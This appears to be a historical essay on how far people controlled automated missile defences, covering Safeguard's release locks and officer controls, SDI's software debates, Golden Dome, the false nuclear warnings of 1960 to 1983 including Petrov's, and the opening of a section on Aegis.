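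Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, designed nearly all of the system. Its engineers then wrote a long history of the project, in which they openly acknowledged how little they had left for officers to do.

### From the President to the missile

Nobody could use Safeguard's missiles until the President had released nuclear weapons. The release went to the combat operations centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, the headquarters of North American air defence. Staff there entered a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority. *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, a chapter of the Bell history, describes how the message travelled to Safeguard's own command centre, the Ballistic Missile Defense Center, in the same mountain. It reached that centre's computer through an entry point that nothing else used, which is how the program identified it as genuine.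 A matching rack of equipment in North Dakota decoded the authority and passed it to the computer that would run the battle. Staff could withdraw the authority by the same route.

A second lock worked on the missiles themselves. *Data Processing System*, another chapter of the history, describes a transmitter at the command centre that sent a coded "enable" message to each missile field. A receiver there checked the message for errors and passed it to an electromechanical switch in every missile's cell. In the safe position, the switch broke the circuits that charged and triggered the firing unit, as well as one of the launch-order signals, so a launch order from the computer would have had no effect. The extra barrier made sense because engineers had discovered in the 1950s that noise on a telephone line could imitate a fire command to a Bomarc missile.

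Once both locks were open, the computer identified and tracked the incoming objects, worked out where an interceptor could meet them, allocated and launched missiles, and guided them to the interception. The radar needed new commands every few milliseconds, on a fixed schedule. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, and in that time the computer would have sent the radar dozens of commands. The Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *How Safeguard would have worked, and would it have worked* (2025) describes the same handover, in which people activated the launch-enable sets and computers then tracked the targets and assigned the interceptors.

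The locks caused trouble. Earlier Army systems had relied on keeping the officers responsible for release close to the weapon, but Safeguard's senior officers were in Colorado and its missiles were in North Dakota. The release also had to be faster than in any system that the government's Nuclear Weapons System Safety Committee had reviewed before. Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach*, the part of the history on lessons learned, criticises the committee for starting its intensive review after the designs had gone to the factory. After another year of review, the committee's suggestions became a requirement for a new launch-enable design. The designers thought this retrospective and unfair.

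Insisting on the locks was reasonable from the government's point of view, because the enabling step was the only point at which the whole defence had to wait for a person. The committee's job was to prevent accidental or unauthorised launches of nuclear missiles. The locks did not address whether the computer had correctly identified what it was shooting at.

### What the officers could still do

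The designers' rule was to automate battle functions wherever feasible and cost effective, and to keep only certain key functions for people. *Safeguard System*, the chapter on the system as a whole, explains that apart from releasing the system, these manual actions were "not a sequential link in its operation". Once released, the system would continue the battle even if nobody touched the controls. The engineers concluded that man was "a controller rather than an operator".

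The commander at Cheyenne Mountain had a screen and a set of manual actions. The chapter on the command centre lists the actions but doesn't define them, so the effects in this table are based on the ordinary meanings of their names.

| Manual action | What it applied to | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile Identification Enable | The whole system | Lets the system label objects hostile and treat them as targets |
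| Spartan Hold Fire | All Spartan missiles | Stops further Spartan launches and leaves the defence to Sprint |
| Nuclear Enable Inhibit | The whole system | Blocks the enabling of the nuclear weapons |
| Hold Fire | One target | Prevents a launch against that target |
| Cease Engage | One target | Breaks off an engagement that has begun |
| Force Intercept | One target | Orders an interception that the program has not chosen |

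Hostile Identification Enable is the least obvious of these. Safeguard's engineers recorded it as a single on-or-off setting in the computer's status unit, next to the setting for the Nuclear Employment Authority. That suggests it gave the program permission to decide which objects were hostile. In SAGE, an identification officer had made that judgement, one aircraft at a time. The Tactical Director, the commander's deputy for the battle, had a separate action called Hostile Identification, which may have been closer to the SAGE officer's job. The Tactical Director could also change the defence mode and the allocation of missiles, and control the launch and detonation of individual missiles.

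Some orders from Cheyenne Mountain, which the engineers called "controls", took effect in North Dakota automatically. Others, called "directives", appeared on an officer's screen at the site and took effect only when that officer acted, which gave the officer a chance to question them. The computer checked both kinds of order and informed the officer if one was meaningless or out of sequence.

An officer had the authority on paper to stop the whole defence, half of it, or a single shot. But Bell Laboratories reports that the Army had asked for several of these actions because they were useful in anti-aircraft systems, "even though they were ineffective for ABM systems" (ABM means anti-ballistic missile). It names Hold Fire, Force Intercept and Command Destruct, an order to blow up an interceptor in flight. The designers regretted the cost of the extra software and thought that a "hard-nosed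 and realistic examination" of what a person had to do would have produced a much simpler console. Two of the three ways of using the light pen went unused.

Against aircraft, Hold Fire protects a friendly pilot whose transponder has failed. It lost its value in missile defence because no friendly warhead would descend on a Minuteman field, and an officer who held fire on a real warhead would lose a silo. Force Intercept helps only if the officer notices a dangerous object that the program has rejected as a target. Even then, the rejection may be correct, since a warhead that will land in an empty field is not worth an interceptor.

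The designers' view is a little too dismissive, though. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar tracked satellites as well as warheads, and a commander who learned in time that a particular object was a satellite would have had a good use for Hold Fire. The controls over the whole system are easier to defend, because a commander who learned that the warning was false could withdraw the nuclear authority or stop all the Spartans without working through the targets one by one.

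The equipment shows how much importance the designers gave the officers. The computer at the missile site had ten processors, including spares, and could replace a failed part during a battle. The command centre's computer had one processor and no spare. The engineers justified this by saying that the command centre did not control radars or missiles in flight, so a failure there would not materially affect the defence. SAGE, by contrast, had a complete duplicate computer because its officers could not have fought without a working computer.

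### Permission for a defence and approval of a shot

The time available explains most of this. In the earlier example, an officer had about 20 minutes to decide while a bomber crossed 300 km. A long-range warhead, travelling at roughly 7 km a second, would cross the same distance in about 43 seconds, less than the two minutes the example allowed for processing.

Safeguard's radars had a much longer range than that and its computers were much faster, so the example needs new numbers, which are round assumptions and not the system's actual performance. Suppose the long-range radar detects a warhead 3,000 km away, and Spartan is to meet it 600 km away after a flight of 150 seconds. The warhead covers 1,050 km during Spartan's flight, so Spartan must launch by the time the warhead is 1,650 km away, which is 193 seconds after detection. If the machine needs 10 seconds to establish the track, a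 person has about three minutes to decide.

For Sprint, suppose the site radar detects the warhead at 700 km. Sprint flies for 10 seconds and meets the warhead at 60 km, so it must launch by the time the warhead reaches 130 km. The warhead takes 81 seconds to get there. Processing takes 10 of those seconds, which leaves the officer 71 seconds to decide.

With three minutes for one warhead, an officer could look at the track, ask a colleague and press a button. But the treaty limited the site to a hundred interceptors, and if enough warheads to need all of them arrived together, the officer would have less than two seconds for each decision. The officer with 20 bombers had a minute for each. Approving the warheads in groups would allow more time per decision, but an officer who approved forty at once would no longer be judging them individually.

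There is much more time to give permission for the whole defence, because that decision does not have to wait for Safeguard's own radars. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to North Dakota. If sensors outside Safeguard report the launch 25 minutes before impact, and the last useful moment for Spartan comes four minutes before impact, about 21 minutes remain for the warning to reach the President and for the release to come back, almost exactly the time the officer had against the bomber. The command centre was there partly to collect such early warnings.

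So a person could still make one decision at roughly the old speed, provided it was about the defence as a whole, but he made it on different evidence. An officer who committed a fighter in SAGE had a particular track in front of him. The people who released Safeguard would often have done so before its radars had detected a single warhead, judging whether an attack was under way. The program would later identify the warheads and select which ones to shoot at.

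The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit Safeguard badly. People had to open the locks before any missile could launch, which sounds like a human in the loop, but after release nobody had to approve any target. The officers were on the loop for each engagement, with a second or two per warhead to intervene in a large attack. People can firmly control whether such a system starts and still have very loose control over it, because nobody checks what it shoots at.

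Submarine-launched missiles reduced even the larger time allowance. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast might reach its target in ten minutes. If warning came eight minutes before impact and the same four-minute deadline applied, the President and everyone between him and the missile field would have had four minutes in total.

### Minutes for a President

The shortage of time was already part of the public argument over Safeguard in 1969. Time reported that some opponents thought the system unnecessary because the President could launch the Minuteman missiles it was supposed to protect as soon as he knew of an attack, and the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. But he would have only minutes to decide. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, answered that no President should have to launch his missiles, and so ensure the deaths of 100 million people on each side,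 because somebody had reported that destruction seemed imminent.

Foster's answer is a strong argument for a defence that somebody can release quickly. Launching Minuteman on a false warning would start a nuclear war. Releasing Safeguard by mistake might launch nothing, because the radars would find no warheads. If a false radar detection did trigger an interceptor, it would cause a nuclear explosion high above North America, which would be very bad but would not kill 100 million people. A President could therefore accept weaker evidence for releasing Safeguard than for launching Minuteman.

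But weaker evidence and less time also strengthen the case for delegating the decision. If the President is asleep or in an aeroplane, four minutes may not be enough to find him, and a defence that needs his permission may never fire. In a crisis, he could give a commander the authority in advance, but the commander would have no more time and would depend on the same sensors. Safeguard's designers kept release as a human act and put their effort into making it fast, rather than going further and letting the warning system release the defence by itself.

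There were also reasons to be slow to fire. Opponents of Sentinel, Safeguard's predecessor, had worried that interceptors near cities might explode accidentally or too soon after launch. A nuclear burst above the atmosphere could also black out radar for tens of seconds. Spartan's designers gave it a warhead that reduced this effect but could not eliminate it, and an attacker might cause a blackout deliberately. Safeguard had a hundred interceptors, and any fired at a false alarm would be unavailable for a real attack.

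On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on a vote that could have stopped Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

### Software that nobody could try out

Once people had given permission, everything depended on the program. SAGE's program had contained 75,000 instructions. Safeguard's real-time programs, together with the operating system and the exercise software, contained 735,000, and the designers wrote nearly 2.5 million instructions in all.

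Time noted the worry that such a complicated assembly of computers might not be reliable, especially since nobody could test it under conditions that simulated a nuclear attack. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider developed the point in an essay for a book against Safeguard that Abram Chayes and Jerome Wiesner edited in 1969. He argued that large programs come to work properly through use, as users run into faults and programmers repair them, often for years. A missile defence program could not be improved this way, because its first day of real use might also be its last. The book was produced in a hurry, but even a reader at the CIA, in *Comments on ABM* (1969), said the editors had done an impressive job in the time they had.

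Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, also argued that the defender has to guess which of a great many possible decoys and tricks the enemy will use. A program can therefore work exactly as designed and still fail because the enemy attacks in a way its designers didn't expect. Engineers were divided enough over the system that IEEE Spectrum (1969), their professional magazine, printed a case against it by George Rathjens, recently of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and a case for it by Donald Brennan.

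The designers' testing was impressive. They divided the site's computer into two parts. One ran the battle program, and the other invented an attack and fed simulated radar echoes into the receiver. The battle program responded as it would in a war, and the second part supplied the responses of imaginary missiles. The engineers wrote and ran thousands of test cases this way. For some of the software, they also required a programmer to defend every box of a flowchart before a small group of colleagues, and to persuade a senior colleague before making even a minor change. According to *Safeguard System*, mistakes in minor changes stopped once this rule was in place.

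They also fired real interceptors from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and learned things no simulation could have shown them. For instance, a rocket's empty fuel tank breaks up as it falls, and the computer has to distinguish the pieces from the warhead. Bell Laboratories calls the data on tank breakup vital to the project's success.

The tanks in those tests were American, however. To distinguish Soviet warheads from Soviet debris, the designers needed measurements of Soviet missiles at the frequencies their radars used. They asked for these repeatedly from 1967 to 1972, but never received any at the frequency of the Missile Site Radar, and those at the lower frequency stayed scarce and incomplete. The engineers filled the gap with modelling and with simulations that they could not always validate. This left a weakness in identification that no officer at a console could have made up for,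 because he would have seen the program's classification and had no better measurements of his own.

The designers acknowledged that they could not exhaustively test every kind of attack. They set the acceptance tests at the traffic level they had designed the system for, and it passed. Afterwards they offered Safeguard as proof that a large weapons system could meet its specifications on schedule. That does answer the critics who had said nobody could build the system.

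It doesn't answer Licklider, and the contractor seems to have known this. Spinardi found in the Nixon archives that Bell Laboratories had warned the administration in April 1970 that the system would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to military missions. An Army analysis estimated that the first phase would save only 20 of 1,000 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. Much of this weakness came from the size of the enemy's force and from the single large radar at each site, which the enemy could destroy, rather than from programming faults. Each part performed satisfactorily in tests, but few people thought the tests reproduced the demands of a large nuclear attack.

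### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a much larger defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which newspapers called "Star Wars". Its most valuable targets were missiles that had just left the ground. A rising booster is slow and bright and still carries its warheads, so one hit can destroy several warheads that would otherwise have to be hit separately. But such a defence would have to act even sooner after launch than Safeguard, and coordinate far more weapons.

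David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US Navy, joined the programme's panel on computing for battle management in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He explained his reasons in a series of short essays. He argued that the designers could not write a reliable specification because they could not know exactly what the software would face. They also could not test it under realistic conditions before it had to work, and a battle would be over too quickly for programmers to find and repair faults during it. He did not think that better programming methods or artificial intelligence would remove these difficulties, and he concluded that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the system.

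This was Licklider's argument again, and it had much more effect. Webber (2014), in *The problem of missile defence*, thinks such arguments began to register with the Reagan administration only after the resignation. He is reviewing *Arguments That Count*, in which Rebecca Slayton, a specialist in technology policy, asks why the physical difficulties of missile defence attracted expert attention for decades before the computing difficulties did. She explains the delay by experts' "disciplinary repertoire", the rules, knowledge and habits they use to present part of a political dispute as a technical matter. Physicists could calculate what a nuclear burst did to a radar beam, while programmers in 1969 could draw on experience to argue that large programs always contain surprises, but had much less that resembled a calculation.

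Slayton persuasively explains the argument's reception but leaves open whether the argument was right, and the Pentagon had a serious reply. The Eastport group, the panel that Parnas had left, reported at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers chose an architecture that made it simpler. It criticised plans for a tightly centralised system and proposed many loosely connected parts, each able to fight largely on its own. Engineers could test the parts separately, and one failure would not bring down the rest.

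That would reduce one danger, since an error in one satellite's program would not have to disable the whole shield. But loosely connected weapons still have to divide the targets between them, or they will waste shots on the same missile. They would also probably run copies of the same program, so an attack that fooled one could fool them all. The change of architecture therefore makes the total collapse Parnas feared somewhat less likely, but it does not answer his objection about the unknown enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment, which studied the programme at Congress's request, sided more with the sceptics. It concluded in 1988 that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time anyone used such a system in a real war.

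### Twenty-eight seconds

By then Congress had also taken up the question of who would fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit* describes a Pentagon timetable in which space-based interceptors would launch about 58 seconds after the Soviet missiles. The sensors would take about 30 seconds to detect the attack, leaving the American commander 28 seconds to decide whether to switch on the defence.

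The 28 seconds come from the same kind of subtraction as before. The interceptors needed at least two minutes to reach a booster, so if a booster burns for three minutes, they have to launch within the first 60 seconds. The first 30 seconds pass before anyone knows of the attack.

Critics had long claimed that a defence this fast would have to be automatic. Late in 1987 Congress passed an amendment requiring people to initiate the firing of any strategic defence. Its supporters called it "PTL", for "people that launch". Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, assured a senator that the amendment did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans. "Man will make the final engagement decision," he wrote. He also judged that the defence would lose little if the decision came between 40 and 100 seconds after the Soviet launch.

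Abrahamson's upper figure gives the commander 70 seconds after the first detection instead of 28. Interceptors would then leave 100 seconds after the missile's launch and, after flying for 120 seconds, arrive at 220. That is in time for a missile that burns for five minutes, the longest burn time in the Monitor's report, but 40 seconds too late for one that burns for three. The Soviet Union could therefore have taken away the commander's extra time by building faster-burning missiles. Lasers would have restored some of it because their beams arrive almost at once.

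His phrase "final engagement decision" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a person approves each shot, as in SAGE, or that a person switches on a defence that then chooses its own targets, as in Safeguard. Against a large attack, only the second is possible in 28 seconds. According to a battle-management report for the programme, people would at first make some of the decisions about allocating weapons, but computers would eventually take over those too. The report concluded that officers could not run many aspects of the battle themselves, because too much uncertain information would arrive too fast. An amendment that requires people to "initiate" the firing is compatible with all of these arrangements.

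Pentagon officials gave a better answer to the charge of haste when they told The Christian Science Monitor that a surprise attack was highly unlikely and that the commander would probably have seen days or weeks of rising tension. The President might by then have delegated the authority to him. That is plausible, and it means that most of the thinking could happen before the 28 seconds began. But a commander who has spent a week expecting an attack is also more likely to believe a false report of one. In peacetime, when he might be more sceptical, politicians might have to give the go-ahead, and the researchers were not sure how the politicians could do that in the time available.

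No one had worked out what the commander would look at, either. Dale Seastrom, who managed Ford Aerospace's work on the programme, said that to his knowledge "virtually no work" had gone into how people would control the system. The company was paying for a trial control centre itself, partly to find out whether a person could switch the system on in time.

### Golden Dome

The United States never deployed the Strategic Defense Initiative's space-based interceptors, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile shield over the whole country, including large numbers of interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in the boost phase. The administration later named the shield Golden Dome. The order covers weapons, sensors and supply chains, but not who would authorise a shot. The Defense Department's general directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human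 judgment over the use of force", but officials could claim to meet that standard whether a commander approves each engagement or enables the whole shield.

Computers and sensors have improved enormously since 1988, but this helps the commander less than one might hope. If new sensors detected a launch in 15 seconds instead of 30, and interceptors in closer orbits arrived in 90 seconds instead of 120, the commander would have 75 seconds to decide against a missile that burns for three minutes. That is nearly three times what the earlier timetable allowed, and enough to confirm a warning with a second sensor before switching on the defence. But if the enemy launched fifty missiles together, the commander would have only a second and a half for each.

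## False missile warnings, 1960 to 1983: when people disbelieved the computer

Before anyone could release a defence like Safeguard, somebody had to believe that an attack was under way. The warning came from a separate network of radars, satellites and computers, which had no weapons of its own. Several times between 1960 and 1983, an American or Soviet network gave warning of a nuclear attack that was not happening, and each time people rejected the warning. The people on duty were judging whether an attack existed, one step before any decision to fire, and an officer who believed the alarm could only have passed it on. These false alarms are therefore weaker proof that a person in the loop works than writers often suggest.

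By 1979 the American network used satellites to detect the heat of a rising missile's motor and ground radars to track the missile itself some minutes later. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call checking one kind of sensor against the other a fundamental feature of the design. The two kinds make different mistakes. A hot spot on the ground may look like a missile motor to a satellite, but no radar track will match it. A dead rocket falling from orbit gives a radar track but has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

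The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Cheyenne Mountain. NORAD sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command posts. Satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to all four places. Duty officers discussed anything doubtful in a "missile display conference". If the data still looked threatening, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders, and a "missile attack conference" would have brought in the President. In the eighteen months from January 1979, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America and 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none had ever led to a missile attack conference.

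### The moon and a falling rocket

In October 1960 a new warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the network reported a missile attack. Radars of this type gave about 15 minutes' warning. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, far longer than one from a missile. If the radar sends more pulses before the echo returns, it can match the echo to the wrong pulse and place the object much too close. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that people quickly realised the report was false, but not who worked it out or how. The incident is good evidence that engineers overlook things, but it is weak evidence about human judgement because those details are missing.

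The duty officer's reasoning is much clearer in a lesser-known alarm. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three West Coast radars had indicated, with "high confidence", that a submarine had launched a missile which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

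The officer was right because he departed from the rules. But part of his evidence was that time had passed and nothing had happened, and waiting is an acceptable test only when the missile seems to be heading for open sea. Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that he could have put the President on the line at once, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

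A few weeks earlier, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which remained in use as a warning sensor after Safeguard ended, had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris. An officer who hears "high confidence" needs to know whether it applies to the object's path or its identity.

### An exercise that looked like an attack

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was far more convincing. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes displays with the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The count was 1,400 missiles, according to *Epic Incidents of History*, USENIX slides reconstructing the accident.

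The apparent attack came from a tape that officers at NORAD loaded while preparing a test. They first tried a tape whose data was tagged as test data, but the connection failed. They then tried a second tape, which had no tag. They thought the device was still disconnected, but it sent the data to the live system. By coincidence, the last genuine message from a satellite ground station was numbered 001 and the tape began at 002, so the false messages seemed to follow on correctly. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that testers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

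In a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained to Carter how officers had responded. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. This could not have happened in a real mass attack. The USENIX slides add that the time of day in the false data did not fit. Brown wrote that the officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. Missiles from submarines take roughly 10 to 15 minutes to arrive, so in a real attack the first warheads would have landed between two and nine minutes after that judgment.

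By then at least ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off, though the President was not on board. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019) writes that the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown assured Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Kimball's account contradicts Brown's, but Forden's is compatible with it if the crews received a warning and no order to act on it.

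### Two missiles, then two hundred

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

The screen at SAC cleared, then showed a different attack. According to Brown's memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first alarm. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

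Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false. The officers gave three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the course of any plausible attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens.

The fault was in a 46-cent chip. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so 000 could become 002, 020 or 200, and the counts from that night do consist of twos and zeros. NORAD's own display received its information by another route, so its staff, who had the best view of the sensors, did not know that the other command posts were receiving false warnings until SAC rang them.

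The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the procedures, such a conference triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to fly, and took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

Three days later the same fault produced another false warning of an attack, despite a program that engineers had installed to catch it. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD's staff immediately declared that they had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

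Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, gives a less reassuring account in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes. In his account, Odom wakes Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then calls again to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski is convinced that the United States must hit back. One minute before Brzezinski intends to call the President, Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems have detected nothing. The Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits Kimball's date better, since Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

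Whichever date is correct, Brzezinski was in a much worse position to judge the warning than the duty officers, who could compare several displays. He had only a number given to him by telephone, which was not enough for him to find reasons to doubt the warning himself. He also heard about the alarm before he heard that others doubted it.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the bunker from which the Soviet Union monitored its warning satellites.

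The system had been in service for about a year. Its designers had the satellites look at the edge of the Earth, partly to avoid false alarms. From this angle, a rising missile would stand out against black space, and light from clouds would have to pass through a lot of air. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up that night so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor. This may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service.

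Petrov had far fewer ways to check a warning than the Americans did. Soviet border radars could not detect an intercontinental missile until it rose above their horizon, well into its half-hour flight. In the first minutes he had only the satellite report and his knowledge of how a war might start. He had repeatedly heard that the Americans would begin with a massive strike. "You can do little damage with just five missiles," he said later. He also told interviewers that he had refused to pass the alert to his superiors.

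His reasoning was sensible but not conclusive. Soviet planners also feared a small strike aimed at the country's leaders, and five missiles could have been the start of one. The same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion in November 1979, when the false attack was the massive strike officers had trained to expect. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake.

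The story also depends heavily on interviews that Petrov gave years later. There is other evidence for the false alarm and its cause, but only his word for what he was thinking, and people tend to remember a frightening decision as more orderly than it was. Passing on the alarm would not necessarily have started a war, either. Forden suggests that the Soviet command might not have wanted to act on data from a new and unique system.

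### What let people say no

Officers established that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false by checking independent sensors. To do this they needed a screen that did not depend on the faulty part and enough training to look at it, but no unusual insight. At SAC in June 1980, the direct sensor data and NORAD's count reached the building by different routes, so the faulty chip could corrupt only one of them. In SAGE, by contrast, an officer who called up radar data to check a track was usually looking at output from the same machine that had fed the track.

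Officers disbelieved the June 1980 warning partly because the attack it showed made no strategic sense, and Petrov had little else to go on in 1983. In November 1979, however, strategic implausibility gave no help. It is an unreliable defence against false warnings because it depends on how the machine fails. If the faulty chip in June 1980 had put a steady, believable number on every screen, the officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubting the warning.

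Time mattered in every case. Six minutes is very little time to decide whether a nuclear war has begun, but it is enough to make a telephone call and look at another display. By comparison, the commander in the Strategic Defense Initiative's timetable would have had 28 seconds.

In all these alarms, officers who were unsure could also wait, and no missiles would be fired while they did. Once officers had released Safeguard, by contrast, the computer would have continued to run the battle without them. The Soviet Union later moved partway toward this kind of automation with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the rest of the missile force.

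The June alarms are a small test of how much the default matters. SAC's standing instruction was to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and the controller did so within two minutes although NORAD could see nothing. Brown noted that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The precaution was sensible, since bombers on the ground were easy targets and starting an engine is easy to undo. But the same doubts that prevented a nuclear response did not stop the crews from starting their engines, because the rule was to start them without waiting for confirmation.

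### A record made up of survivors

All of these false alarms ended well. People who cite them as evidence tend to forget that the list could hardly include one that ended badly, because if someone had believed a warning and launched, there might be nobody left to write about it.

Even without that difficulty, four alarms are a small sample. If each has a probability p of leading to a nuclear launch, the chance that n alarms pass without one is (1 − p)^n. If p were one in five, there would still be about a 41 per cent chance of no launch in four alarms. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, four alarms without a launch rule out only values of p above about 53 per cent. Counting all 147 conferences on possible threats would lower that limit to about 2 per cent, but few of them resembled a real attack, so they were much easier to dismiss.

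The selection effect weakens the evidence further. If historians could exist only where every alarm had ended harmlessly, they would find a perfect record whether p was one in a thousand or one in two. A nuclear war in 1979 would probably have left some historians alive, so the effect is only partial. Secrecy adds a milder bias. The public did not learn of a six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012, and there is little reason to think the Soviet list is complete.

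The record also doesn't show whether officers would have dismissed a real attack as a false alarm. They assessed about two possible threats a week, none of which was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time, just like the best judge in NORAD. Only a real attack could have shown the difference between them. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked the harder question of whether the controllers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

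### Judgement, organisation and luck

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the electronics had produced false information but "the human part correctly evaluated it", and that the United States had at no point been close to nuclear war. Brown drew a similar lesson from the November 1979 incident, praising a design that let human judgement override computer mistakes. But the GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

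Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials were complacent. They blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for alarms that he attributes to their design of the command system. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. Sagan also argues that the outcome might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them looked threatening enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that morning, officers checking the sensors would have found real launches.

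Bruce Blair, another critic whom the Archive cites, notes that in the late 1970s the United States made launching under attack an established option, which weakened the older safeguard of waiting until an attack was confirmed. Officers could no longer wait for an explosion before deciding whether a warning was real.

People deserve the credit, including whoever decided in advance to send sensor data directly to SAC and the Pentagon. In 1979 and 1980, the duty officers mostly compared the warnings with that data, which the system's design encouraged. Individual judgement mattered more on 3 October 1979, when an officer declined to make a call the rules required, and it mattered most in Petrov's case, because he had no second sensor to check. Some factors were luck, such as the number of false launch detections that sunlight caused.

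After June 1980, the Air Force made human judgement part of its formal warning procedure. It also changed the format of NORAD's test message and gave NORAD a display of what it was transmitting. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records a new rule that SAC would not alert its crews until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors. Under this rule, the bombers' engines would have stayed off on both 3 and 6 June. In a real attack from submarines, however, the crews would have had less time to get off the ground.

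## Aegis: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the USS Gettysburg in 2024

The duty officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check one kind of sensor against another, and they had no weapons to fire. The captain of a warship has missiles ready and may have only a few minutes before an attacker can hit the ship. Since the 1980s, the US Navy has relied on Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles, to defend ships against such attacks.

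Its radar, the AN/SPY-1, steers its beams electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can watch many aircraft at once. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, reports that the current version can track more than a hundred targets. The ship's computers turn the radar returns into tracks, attach IFF replies to them, and exchange the tracks with other ships by radio data link.

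The crew fights from a room called the combat information centre. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the captain and his senior officers sat facing four screens, each 42 inches square, which showed the tracks as symbols on a map. Each operator also had a small readout that listed the details of one selected track, including its course, speed, altitude, range and IFF codes. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so people had to judge it.

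The captain chooses beforehand how much of an engagement to leave to the computer. At the manual extreme, people select the target, assign the missile and fire it. In between, the computer prepares the engagement, but an operator must authorise the launch. At the automatic extreme, the computer fires at any track that meets conditions the captain has set, such as a certain speed, height and direction of approach, unless somebody orders it to hold fire. A captain who uses the automatic setting decides about a whole class of tracks, perhaps hours before any of them appears.

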